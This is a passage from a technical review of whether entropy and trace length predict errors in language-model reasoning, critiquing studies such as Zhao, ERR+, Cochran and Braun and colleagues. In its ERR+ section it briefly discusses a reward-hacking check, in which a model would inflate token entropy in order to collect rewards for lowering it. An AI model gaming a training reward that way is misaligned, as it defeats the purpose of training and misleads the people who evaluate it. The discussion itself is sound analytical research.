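Answer entropy measured from only five completions often rises by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent throughout the trace. The measured entropy still rises between two successive steps about a third of the time, and 80 percent of traces with four measurements contain at least one rise. If the model always gives the same answer, the measured entropy stays at zero and the trace is always monotone.

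The flag therefore depends on how uncertain the model is, as well as on how that uncertainty changes over the trace. A trace is automatically monotone if the model is certain from the start, but usually isn't if the model stays uncertain. This may be why the accuracy gap barely changed when Zhao used three or ten completions instead of five. More completions reduce the noise, but entropy still rises mainly in traces where the model is uncertain.

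Another of Zhao's checks, in which the pilot result was identical for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats, is less informative than it looks. The entropy of five answers can take only seven values, and the two closest are 0.105 nats apart. If all five completions contain an answer, no smaller rise is possible, so changing the tolerance within the tested range cannot affect the result.

The flag seems to measure more than difficulty. Zhao controlled for trace length, question length and the agreement among three complete solutions, and monotone traces still had 2.4 times the odds of being right. But this agreement is a coarse measure of difficulty, since it can take only three values.

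### The total fall in entropy

Zhao also found that the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness. In the pilot, its rank correlation with correctness (which compares the order of the values, not their size) was −0.06 (p = 0.31). The average fall was slightly smaller for right answers (0.85 bits) than for wrong ones (0.98 bits). Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters but its magnitude does not.

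Despite this, the level of entropy may still be informative, because the total fall measures only the difference between the starting and final entropy. A trace that stays at zero and a trace that stays at 1.92 bits both have a total fall of zero, although the first is much more likely to be right. Easy problems can have small falls because their answer entropy is already low at the start.

The null result also does not hold in general. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the study with four models on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 benchmarks, after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. For Zhao's main model, the correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness was −0.02 on GSM8K but +0.41 on MATH-500. Only two of the eight combinations of model and benchmark met the registered criterion for a negligible correlation.

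Differences in starting entropy could explain this. If all traces start with the same entropy, ranking them from largest to smallest total fall gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest final entropy. Similar starting entropies are more likely on hard problems, where one step is seldom enough for the model to reach the answer. On GSM8K, differences in starting entropy can hide the effect of final entropy.

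Cochran replicated Zhao's accuracy gap between monotone and non-monotone traces. For Zhao's main model, the gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, close to Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3. The gap was also clearly positive for Mistral and Llama models on both benchmarks.

However, the entropy after the last step had a higher AUROC than the monotone flag in all eight combinations. The comparison favours final entropy, partly because it can take seven values while the flag takes only two. Cochran also computed final entropy from the last five answers and counted a problem as solved if the most common of them was right. When those answers split 2–1–1–1, the most common one comes from only two completions and is less likely to be right, whatever happened earlier in the trace. Zhao appears to have scored the answer in the original trace instead, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

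The flag was almost useless for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model that Cochran tested. Only 1.3 percent of its GSM8K traces and three of its 500 MATH-500 traces were monotone, so it flagged nearly every trace. The number of entropy rises still predicted errors. A yes-or-no flag fails on long traces even if entropy rarely rises at any one step. If entropy has a 10 percent chance of rising at each step, 66 percent of traces with four changes are monotone, but only 1.5 percent of those with 40 are.

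But this test is probably weak evidence about complete reasoning traces. The model got 34 percent of the GSM8K problems right, whereas *ERR+* reports 90.3 percent for the same model with responses averaging 1,270 tokens. Cochran stopped traces at 600 tokens and completions at 150. Many completions probably ended before the model reached an answer, and the scoring program then used the last number in the text.

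### The slope of token entropy

Token entropy gives a much finer curve, with a value at every token and no extra completions. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, summarised such curves for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded three measures of uncertainty at each token:

- the entropy of the probability distribution
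- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is 0.5
- the squared gradient of p, which reflects how much p would change if the model's parameters were slightly different.

They computed each measure for the next token and for the model's eventual final answer, which gives six curves. They summarized each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. A logistic regression used these 30 features to predict whether the final answer was right. ProntoQA, the second benchmark, consists of small logic problems.

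| AUROC | GSM8K, all 30 features | GSM8K, token entropy only | ProntoQA, all 30 features | ProntoQA, token entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.532 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.544 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.664 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.600 |

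The five token-entropy features alone captured most of the predictive signal on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, the results for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 were close to chance, even though Qwen 2.5 had the best score on GSM8K. Both models are very small and may have mostly guessed on ProntoQA, as Llama 3.3 70B probably did on GPQA Diamond.

Token entropy was higher in wrong traces than in right ones at every stage, and it usually fell less steeply. The regression cannot show whether the level or the slope matters more, because the averages almost determine the slope. If a curve is a straight line, its slope per token is the difference between the first-quarter and last-quarter averages divided by three quarters of the trace's length. Grünefeld and colleagues report that the regression weights of the slope and fit features increased as the trace grew, but weights are hard to interpret when the features overlap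 this much.

The relationship between the straightness of the entropy curve and correctness varies by model. Correct traces had straighter curves than incorrect ones in Llama 3.1, but the reverse was true in the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen 3.

They also reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, which could in principle be an early warning. But for many problems, the first 300 tokens may be the whole trace. The result is probably from Qwen 2.5, the only model that scored above 0.80 on complete traces. Ordinary models write short solutions to these problems, and Zhao's larger Qwen 2.5 model averaged 235 tokens on GSM8K.

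*InfoDensity* (2026) suggests that changes in token entropy indicate correctness only over many steps. The change at a single step predicted whether that step was correct about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53. Over whole traces on four mathematics benchmarks, average entropy fell faster and ended lower when the answer was right. The single-step result is compatible with the entropy spike that Zhu and colleagues found at the first mistake, because later steps can be wrong without a further rise in entropy.

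The low entropy at the end of correct traces may arise partly because models often restate an answer once they have found it, and restated text is easy to predict. A trace that ends at the token limit may never reach the restatement.

### Smooth and uneven curves

The uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics is that people spread information evenly through what they say, which makes it easier to follow. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether good reasoning traces also spread information evenly. They averaged token entropy over each step and rescaled each trace so that its lowest step was 0 and its highest was 1. They measured overall unevenness by the variance of the rescaled values, and local unevenness by the number of changes between neighbouring steps that were more than three standard deviations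 from the average change.

Rescaling removes the level of entropy, so doubling every value leaves both scores unchanged. This makes the experiment a fairly clean comparison of the shape of the entropy curve with its level. The researchers tested three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four mathematics benchmarks. For each problem, they sampled five traces and chose one by its score.

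Choosing the trace with the fewest sudden changes gave higher accuracy than choosing the one with the lowest average entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the same accuracy in the other. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, accuracy was 69 percent with the fewest sudden changes and 60 percent with the lowest average entropy, compared with 67 percent for an average trace. The differences on MinervaMath were only about 1 point.

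Choosing the most uneven trace overall was less reliable. It beat low entropy in six combinations, lost in four and tied in two. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on HMMT 2025, the most even traces did best, with 27 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for the most uneven. Choosing the trace with the fewest sudden changes gives more consistent gains, but it may partly select for short traces, because a longer trace has more steps that can exceed the threshold.

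The average entropy curves on AIME 2025 look like those in *InfoDensity*. Entropy in correct traces fluctuated at first and then fell towards zero, while entropy in incorrect traces stayed fairly flat, with occasional spikes.

### Falls that come with rises

*ERR+* rewards drops in token entropy during training. The paper reports that correct traces contain more and larger drops than incorrect ones. The reward adds up the drops between consecutive tokens, ignoring those under 0.01 nats, and divides the sum by the logarithm of the trace's length. Only traces with a correct answer receive it. The paper cautions that a drop in entropy does not show that a step is correct.

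But a sum of falls is not a measure of how much uncertainty the model has resolved. Over any sequence,

total falls − total rises = first entropy − last entropy.

If entropy goes from 2 to 0, back to 2 and down to 0 again, the falls add up to 4 and the rises to 2, while the net fall is 2. In a long trace, the total rise and total fall are almost equal. After the first phase of training, the falls in a GSM8K trace added up to about 281 nats on average, far more than the starting and ending entropy could differ, so the rises must have added up to nearly as much. The reward therefore mostly measures how much token entropy fluctuates.

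The paper's evidence that correct and incorrect traces differ is a set of smoothed average curves from AIME 2024. Entropy falls further in the curves for correct traces, which agrees with *InfoDensity*, but the curves do not show how often it falls from one token to the next.

The same identity weakens the paper's check for reward hacking, in which a model would learn to raise entropy artificially so that it could lower it again. The ratio of rises to falls stayed near 1 during training, but it would do so in any long trace, whether or not the model was reward hacking. The number of switches between rising and falling was 40 percent lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the traces were also about 42 percent shorter.

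Training with the entropy reward seems to improve accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 68.4 percent on five benchmarks after this training, compared with 64.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The 68.4 percent is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1 percent, and it includes a second phase that rewards short answers. With the entropy reward alone, accuracy was 66.8 percent. These results do not show that falls in entropy can identify wrong answers.

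Other researchers treat fluctuations in entropy as a warning sign of failure. *EDIS* (2026) reports that two patterns in token entropy are more common in wrong traces: a sustained increase over consecutive tokens, and a rise after entropy has fallen to a low value. This could be compatible with the results of *ERR+* if ordinary reasoning contains many small fluctuations and failing traces contain a few large ones. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures instability using both entropy and changes in the next-token distribution. Accuracy generally fell as instability rose, but the relationship weakened or reversed when most errors came from stable traces.

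### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, propose that models fail in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and later tokens add little information about whether it will fail. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and each additional stretch of text makes failure easier to detect.

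They computed five measures from the probabilities at each token: entropy, the gap between the two most likely tokens, the negative log probability of the most likely token, the number of tokens needed to cover 90 percent of the probability, and the share of listed tokens almost as likely as the top one. The mean and maximum of each gave ten features. They computed these features over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and over the whole trace, after removing text that followed the final answer. For each length, they used a logistic regression to predict failure, then compared the PR-AUCs.

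If an early part of the trace predicts failure better than the whole, the researchers call the best cutoff the commitment point. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma4-31B on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the PR-AUC was 0.430 for the first 256 tokens and 0.374 for the whole trace. But for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the PR-AUC rose from about 0.76 at 128 tokens to 0.82 for the whole trace. The researchers classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset as committed and nine as persistent. Some of these combinations were limited to problems of one difficulty level.

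Stopping early gave a small average gain. Across the 14 committed cases, the best early part of the trace beat the whole trace by a weighted average of 0.013 PR-AUC (95 percent interval 0.005 to 0.020). This average excludes the nine persistent cases.

The statistical support for the two categories is partly circular. Thoria and colleagues report that the early part did better in all 14 committed cases, which would have a probability of 0.00006 if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. But they classified a case as committed only if its best early part did better, so this result was guaranteed. A second test adds the nine persistent cases, six of which matched the prediction, for a total of 20 out of 23. Six or more of the nine would match by chance about 25 percent of the time.

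Choosing the best of several cutoffs also inflates the gain. If six differences were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one would be positive 98 percent of the time. The six parts of a trace overlap, so the actual probability is lower, but still well above 50 percent. The researchers could avoid this by choosing the cutoff on half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half.

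The classification also depends on how certain the difference is. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5-9B counts as persistent although its first 400 tokens outperform the whole trace by 0.029, while GPT-4o counts as committed with a gain of 0.005.

If token entropy predicts failure better when measured over only the early part of a trace, that does not necessarily mean the model has committed to anything. Suppose token entropy is 0.2 bits higher in failing traces over the first 256 tokens and the same in all traces after that. The difference in mean entropy is 0.2 bits over the first 256 tokens but only 0.0125 bits over 4,096 tokens, where ordinary variation can easily hide it. The early difference could come from a wrong choice or from a question that was hard from the start. The categories also describe a model's results on a whole dataset, so a "committed" case can include many individual failures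 of other kinds.

Answer entropy could test more directly whether a model has committed to a wrong path by token 256. If it has, most completions from that point should give the same wrong answer rather than several different ones.

### Shape or magnitude

Zhao concludes that shape is more informative than magnitude, while Thoria and colleagues state that magnitude features are more informative than shape alone. The two conclusions mostly concern different quantities.

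| Study | Type of entropy | Measure of magnitude or level | Measure of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Answer entropy | Total fall, final entropy | Whether and how often entropy rises |
| Thoria and colleagues | Token entropy and related measures | Mean and maximum | None |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Token entropy and related measures | Averages over three parts of the trace | Slope and fit of a straight line |
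| Gwak and colleagues | Token entropy averaged over steps | Mean | Variance and number of sudden changes |

Zhao uses "magnitude" mainly to mean the total fall in entropy, while Thoria and colleagues use it to mean the level of entropy, so a weak result for the total fall is compatible with a strong result for the level. Thoria and colleagues also did not test any feature that describes the order of the entropy values within a trace, so their experiments cannot show that magnitude is a better predictor than shape.

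Token entropy and answer entropy can also differ, since uncertainty about phrasing raises token entropy but not answer entropy. This difference probably matters less to the dispute than the choice of measure, because Cochran and Zhao both used answer entropy, and Cochran still found that the final level was a better predictor than the monotone flag.

Differences between the models also contribute. Zhao's traces had about five steps, so many contained no rise in entropy. Thoria and colleagues included larger models and reasoning models, whose traces can run to thousands of tokens. A single rise means little in a trace that long, but a mean or a count can still vary between traces.

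The scoring explains part of the monotone flag's advantage over final entropy in Zhao's pilot. When the program accepted 73.7 percent of the answers, accuracy was 68.8 percent with the flag and 65.2 percent with final entropy. But 73.7 percent is the share of traces that were monotone, which is the point where the flag works best. Zhao also calculated a score that covers every share of accepted answers, and the two methods nearly tied, with 0.311 for the flag and 0.313 for final entropy (lower is better).

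Gwak and colleagues provide the best evidence that the shape of entropy over a trace adds information beyond its level. They compared the two on the same sets of traces but did not control for length. Thoria and colleagues could test their own claim by adding the slope of token entropy and the number of large rises to their ten features, since they recorded the token probabilities needed to calculate both.

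## Whether entropy predicts more than the length of the trace

Wrong answers usually come with longer traces. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, pooled the output of three reasoning models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Any score that rises with the number of tokens will therefore predict errors. Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so entropy is worth computing only if it predicts errors better than the count does, either alone or combined with it.

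### How length affects an entropy score

Suppose a model solves a problem in 200 tokens, of which 20 have an entropy of 2 bits and 180 have 0.1 bits. The total entropy is 58 bits and the mean is 0.29 bits per token. The model then writes another 200 tokens for a routine check, at 0.1 bits each. The total rises to 78 bits and the mean falls to about 0.20, although the answer is the same. If the check had gone badly and 40 of its tokens had 2 bits, the mean would have risen to about 0.39.

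Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how uncertainty scores changed with length in the GSM8K answers of two models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The summed negative log probability of the answer rose with length, while mean token entropy and accuracy fell. Longer answers therefore looked more certain by mean entropy even though they were wrong more often, so the length trend hid part of the signal in mean entropy instead of inflating it.

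### How well length alone predicts errors

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested trace length as a signal of uncertainty in six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. Most of its ten datasets were multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. In OpenThinker2-32B, which was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, to 0.810 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability of the whole output.

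Devic and colleagues conclude that trace length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. According to the summary of their work in Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length scored 0.62 to 0.79 in their reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 in the models those were trained from.

The training method could have created this link artificially. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, divides the reward signal for each response by the response's length, so a wrong answer is penalized less per token if it is long. To test this, Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the division is not needed for the effect. But both gains are small, and about 70 percent of the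 variant's gain comes from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the two datasets with free-form answers.

Althoubi argues that how well length predicts failure depends more on the type of question than on the model's training. On MATH-500, length scored between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight configurations. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without, and the highest score came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training. Across all benchmarks, length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Solutions to competition problems vary more in length than answers to multiple-choice questions, and harder problems take longer solutions. However, two of Althoubi's four configurations without reasoning are Qwen3 models that had been through reasoning training and were run with the reasoning mode switched off. Only the two Gemma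 models therefore support the claim that reasoning training is unnecessary.

Length is also closely related to token entropy. Devic and colleagues counted how often each trace used the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, such as "maybe" and "wait". In two reasoning models, the median correlation between this count and length was well above 0.8, and in OpenThinker2 the count predicted errors about as well as length did (0.738 against 0.728). The researchers consider these tokens a main reason why length predicts errors.

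Althoubi draws the opposite conclusion, that a count of hedging words works only because it measures length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, but 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part that length explains. Neither result settles which quantity is more basic, because the two measures are so closely correlated that removing one removes most of the other.

### Padding a trace with numbers

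Braun and colleagues separated length from uncertainty by experiment. They asked Gemma 4 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers without any reasoning. They then filled the space reserved for reasoning with a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, …"), followed by the same answer. They used 100 sequence lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked at each length that the same answer was still the model's most likely continuation.

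The summed negative log probability rose because every number adds a small positive amount. The TokUR score also rose. This method makes small random changes to the model's weights, measures how much the token probabilities vary, and adds up the results. Mean token entropy and mean negative log probability fell because counting is very predictable, so the added numbers lowered the averages. For example, if an answer of 10 tokens has a total entropy of 5 bits and 1,000 numbers add 0.01 bits each, the total triples to 15 bits while the mean drops from 0.5 to 0.015 bits per token. A score that used only the probability of the first token hardly changed.

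The experiment shows that sums and averages both change with length when the answer stays the same. It is weaker evidence for the size of the effect in real traces, where the additional text is rarely as predictable as counting. In a failing trace, that text may contain a lot of backtracking, which would raise the mean.

### Comparing traces of similar length

For real traces, Braun and colleagues divided each model's responses to each benchmark into ten equal groups by token count. They calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. They tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA and TriviaQA.

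| Score | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, similar length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 | −0.162 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 | −0.094 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 | −0.050 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 | −0.018 |
| Mean negative log probability | 0.669 | 0.653 | −0.016 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 | −0.015 |

Mean token entropy predicted failure no better than length did across all traces, but it kept nearly all of its predictive power among traces of similar length. TokUR and maximum entropy lost more, as expected, because a sum and a maximum both tend to increase with length.

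The averaged results differ between models. Length control lowered the AUROC of mean entropy from 0.683 to 0.661 in Gemma 4 and from 0.728 to 0.689 in Qwen3.5, but raised it from 0.608 to 0.626 in Magistral. One would expect a rise if mean entropy falls in longer traces, as it did in the GSM8K answers that Vashurin and colleagues studied. Qwen3.5 was the only model in which mean entropy without length control had a higher AUROC than length.

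This method needs many wrong answers. Gemma 4 got 89 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions right, which leaves an average of 11 wrong answers in each group of 100, and probably fewer among the short traces. Braun and colleagues left out responses that hit the token limit or had no readable answer. For Qwen3.5 on Omni-MATH, this removed about 7 percent of the responses, probably including some of the longest failures. Grouping can evaluate a score, but it does not give a user a corrected score for a new trace.

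### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues correct the uncertainty score for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from length, then subtracting the prediction. Suppose the line predicts 0.3 bits of summed entropy per token. A 200-token answer with 75 bits is 15 bits above its prediction, and a 400-token answer with 110 bits is 10 bits below. The shorter answer is therefore more uncertain for its length, even though its total is lower.

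This version needs no labelled answers. It suits tasks such as translation, where output length depends mainly on the input and is only weakly related to quality. For mathematics, where longer answers are wrong more often, they fit a second line that predicts accuracy from length and add that trend back into the score. Fitting the second line requires some answers already marked right or wrong.

On GSM8K, the two-line version made mean token entropy a better predictor of wrong answers. Its score rose from 0.34 to 0.40 for Llama and from 0.29 to 0.40 for Gemma. The score measures how much of the possible gain in accuracy a user gets by rejecting the most uncertain answers first, where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

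Much of this gain may come from using length as a predictor rather than from removing its effect. On the paper's normalised scale, mean entropy in Llama had a slope of −0.098 against length. The first line brings the slope to zero, and restoring the accuracy trend then raises it to about +0.277, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the total shift. The summed negative log probability, which already rose with length, did not improve on average.

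Vashurin and colleagues also caution that a linear fit may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can change from one phase to the next.

### Cutting the trace at the answer

Thoria and colleagues discarded all text after the final-answer marker because they suspected that failing models write more and that the extra text inflates measurements over the whole trace. The cut is simple and needs no fitted trend, but it doesn't remove most of the difference in length. If a model writes 4,000 tokens before a wrong answer and 1,000 before a right one, the first trace is still four times as long after the cut. The cut also requires a recognisable marker, and some combinations of model and dataset had too few failures left to analyse.

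Their early cutoffs control for length better, because a mean over the first 256 tokens covers the same amount of text in every trace at least that long. The whole-trace scores they compare it with still depend on length, particularly those based on a maximum.

### When the grading also depends on length

All of these remedies depend on correct labels. As Althoubi recounts, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) showed that length bias distorts the AUROC if it affects both the uncertainty score and the grading method.

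Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, all correct, and a faulty grader marks 20 of the long ones wrong. A score that only separates long answers from short ones would then reach an AUROC of 0.81 by detecting the grader's mistakes.

Althoubi avoids most of this bias by checking whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Some bias remains because responses that the program cannot match to an option count as wrong, and these tend to be longer, especially from Gemma. Devic and colleagues use a language model as the judge. Response length could in principle bias its grading, though probably not by much when the answers are multiple-choice.

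### Chain length in Zhao's pilot

Length also performed about as well as the monotone flag, which checks whether answer entropy ever rises during a trace. Zhao compared the two on the 300 pilot problems using the risk–coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes as more are accepted. A smaller area under the curve is better. Accepting the traces with the fewest steps first gave an area of 0.310 and the flag gave 0.311, compared with 0.398 for random order and 0.068 for a perfect ranking.

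Part of the flag's signal could come from length, because longer traces are less often monotone. In the pilot, 81.2 percent of traces with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7 percent of those with six or more.

Zhao responds that the flag still predicts correctness after controlling for the number of steps. The partial correlation was 0.179 (p = 0.0018), slightly below the 0.200 without the control. In a regression that included the flag, length and final entropy, the flag's coefficient was much larger than the other two. So the flag seems to measure something other than the number of steps, at least in the pilot. But the effect is weak, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in correctness left after controlling for the number of steps.

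The tie on the risk–coverage curve may also understate the flag's value. A yes-or-no flag cannot rank the monotone traces among themselves, and Zhao appears to have ordered them by the total fall in entropy. That ordering did slightly worse than random order in the pilot.

### Length as evidence of uncertainty

The main objection to controlling for length is that length can itself be evidence of failure. A model that is uncertain about a result may check it again, which lengthens the trace. Comparing that trace only with others of similar length then removes part of the effect of the uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues make the same point when they restore the accuracy trend for mathematics.

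Some evidence supports this view. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the trace lengths of five reasoning models correlated at 0.16 to 0.30 with the time people took on the same puzzles. Length therefore reflects difficulty to some extent, but it seems to reflect other things too. Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels assigned by a language model, and length still predicted errors better than chance among questions at the same level. The padding experiment is not evidence against this, because the researchers, not the model, chose the length of the counting text.

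Whether to control for length therefore depends on the purpose. A filter for unreliable answers should use any information that length provides. To test whether entropy is worth computing, researchers should compare how well length predicts failure alone and in combination with entropy, on questions not used to fit the combination.

The results of Braun and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much entropy adds to length. If length (AUROC 0.686 in the table) and the part of mean entropy unrelated to length (0.658) are both normally distributed, the best combination would score about 0.74, a useful gain over length alone. Some entropy-based scores add less. When Devic and colleagues combined length with their count of high-entropy tokens, the average AUROC in OpenThinker2 rose only from 0.728 to 0.739.

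## Failures that low entropy hides

Entropy is calculated from a model's own probabilities, without reference to the correct answer, so it can predict errors only if training has made the model less certain when it is wrong.

### When falling entropy means progress

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, set out a condition for this. They compare two changes at each step of a trace. One is the fall in answer entropy. The other is the gain for the right answer,

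Δ = log(p after the step / p before the step)

where p is the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from that point. The assumption is that Δ is positive on average over the steps where answer entropy falls. Individual steps can be exceptions, and steps where entropy stays the same or rises don't count.

The researchers prove that falling entropy does not guarantee such a gain. Suppose a model is evenly split between the right answer, 12, and a wrong one, 15, so its answer entropy is 1 bit. A step that raises the probability of either answer to 90 percent lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, but Δ is +0.85 bits if that answer is 12 and −2.32 bits if it is 15.

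The assumption is quite strict, because a loss of probability lowers the logarithm more than an equal gain raises it. If the model favours 12 at 60 percent of such steps, the average probability of the right answer rises from 50 to 58 percent, but the average Δ is −0.42 bits and the assumption fails. It holds only if the model favours 12 at more than 73 percent of the steps. A well-calibrated model would meet this condition easily, because the answers to which it assigns 90 percent probability would be right 90 percent of the time.

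Ordinary pretraining does not ensure that the condition holds. A model that learns to predict text also learns how arguments lead to conclusions, so its reasoning carries information about the answer it will give. But the text may contain persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Training on worked solutions with correct answers connects the reasoning to the truth, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this connection by rewarding traces that end in correct answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues offer this as an explanation, but they assume the condition rather than derive it from any training method.

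### Testing the link to correctness

The team used a simpler measure because testing the assumption at every step would have taken too much computation. They sampled one trace of up to 600 tokens per question from each of 16 models. At regular points in the trace, they sampled 16 continuations and used the answers to estimate the answer entropy and the probability p of the right answer. They then correlated the entropy with −log p across the points in each trace. A coefficient near 1 means the right answer becomes more likely as entropy falls, and a negative one means it becomes less likely.

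| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning raised the coefficient in all of these cases, although the base Qwen model's was already high on GSM8K. In a more controlled test, the team trained the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions, and the model's coefficient went from negative to positive. Scrambling the tokens of the partial traces brought the coefficients of four models close to zero, so text length alone does not produce the link.

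But much of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy. If only two answers are possible, the coefficient is positive whenever the model favours the right one and negative whenever it favours the wrong one. For example, when the probability of the right answer rises from 10 to 50 percent, entropy also rises, from 0.47 to 1 bit. Training that makes a model right more often would therefore raise the coefficient even if nothing else changed. Comparing models on questions that they solve equally often would help separate the effect of accuracy from any other improvement.

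The clearest failure occurred with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose coefficient was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH. The researchers suggest that the link fails to hold when problems are too hard for the model. The token limit may also explain the result, because this model often needs more than 600 tokens. The team counted outputs without a readable answer as a separate "null" answer, so if all 16 continuations run out of tokens, the measured entropy is zero. If four of the 16 continuations from a later point reach the right answer and the other 12 still run out, the entropy rises to 0.81 bits even though the model is closer to solving the problem.

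### Confidence in the right answer on wrong traces

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, reports that language models tend to be more confident on incorrect traces than on correct ones. The study measured something other than confident errors, so this finding is not direct evidence of them.

Guo had Qwen3-8B read solutions that Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o wrote for problems from the MATH dataset. After each step, Guo gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer one token at a time and recorded its probabilities at each position to calculate entropy and cross-entropy. Entropy measures how widely Qwen3-8B spread its probability over all possible tokens. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p for the correct tokens, so a low value means high confidence in the correct answer.

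Entropy followed much the same pattern as in the studies of whole traces. It fell steadily on correct solutions. On incorrect solutions, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects where Qwen2.5-32B was least accurate. In other subjects it sometimes fell, but it stayed higher than on correct solutions. Cross-entropy did not differ consistently between correct and incorrect solutions, but it was often lower on the incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B was therefore often more confident in the right answer when reading a solution that ended in a wrong answer than when reading a correct solution. This does not show that Qwen2.5-32B was confident in its own wrong answers.

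The two results are compatible. Suppose the answer is a single token and, on a correct solution, Qwen3-8B gives that token a probability of 0.3 and gives 0.7 to a word that would begin another step. The entropy is 0.88 bits and the cross-entropy is 1.74 bits. If, on an incorrect solution, it gives the right token 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, the entropy is higher, at 2.52 bits, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 1.32 bits.

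The correct and incorrect solutions also belong to different problems. Harder problems may have longer answers, and the later tokens of a long expression are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. This could lower the average cross-entropy on incorrect solutions without changing the model's confidence about the problem. Since both measures require the known answer, a user who doesn't have it can't use either one to detect errors.

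### Confident errors and the average

Even if wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones on average, many of them can still have low entropy. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2's entropy on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions averaged 0.844 nats when it was right and 1.567 nats when it was wrong. The average for wrong answers would be the same if 30 percent of them had an entropy of only 0.3 nats and the rest averaged 2.11. A threshold between the two averages would then accept that 30 percent.

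Low-entropy errors are also likely in long traces, because a model can make one mistake and then reason consistently from it. Many of the failures that Zhu and colleagues examined followed this pattern, and committed failures can too.

### Invented facts, refusals and citations

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, wrote 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, for which the right response may be to decline. The second set included questions about fictional people, future events and papers that do not exist. Four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters responded to all 200 questions, giving 800 responses.

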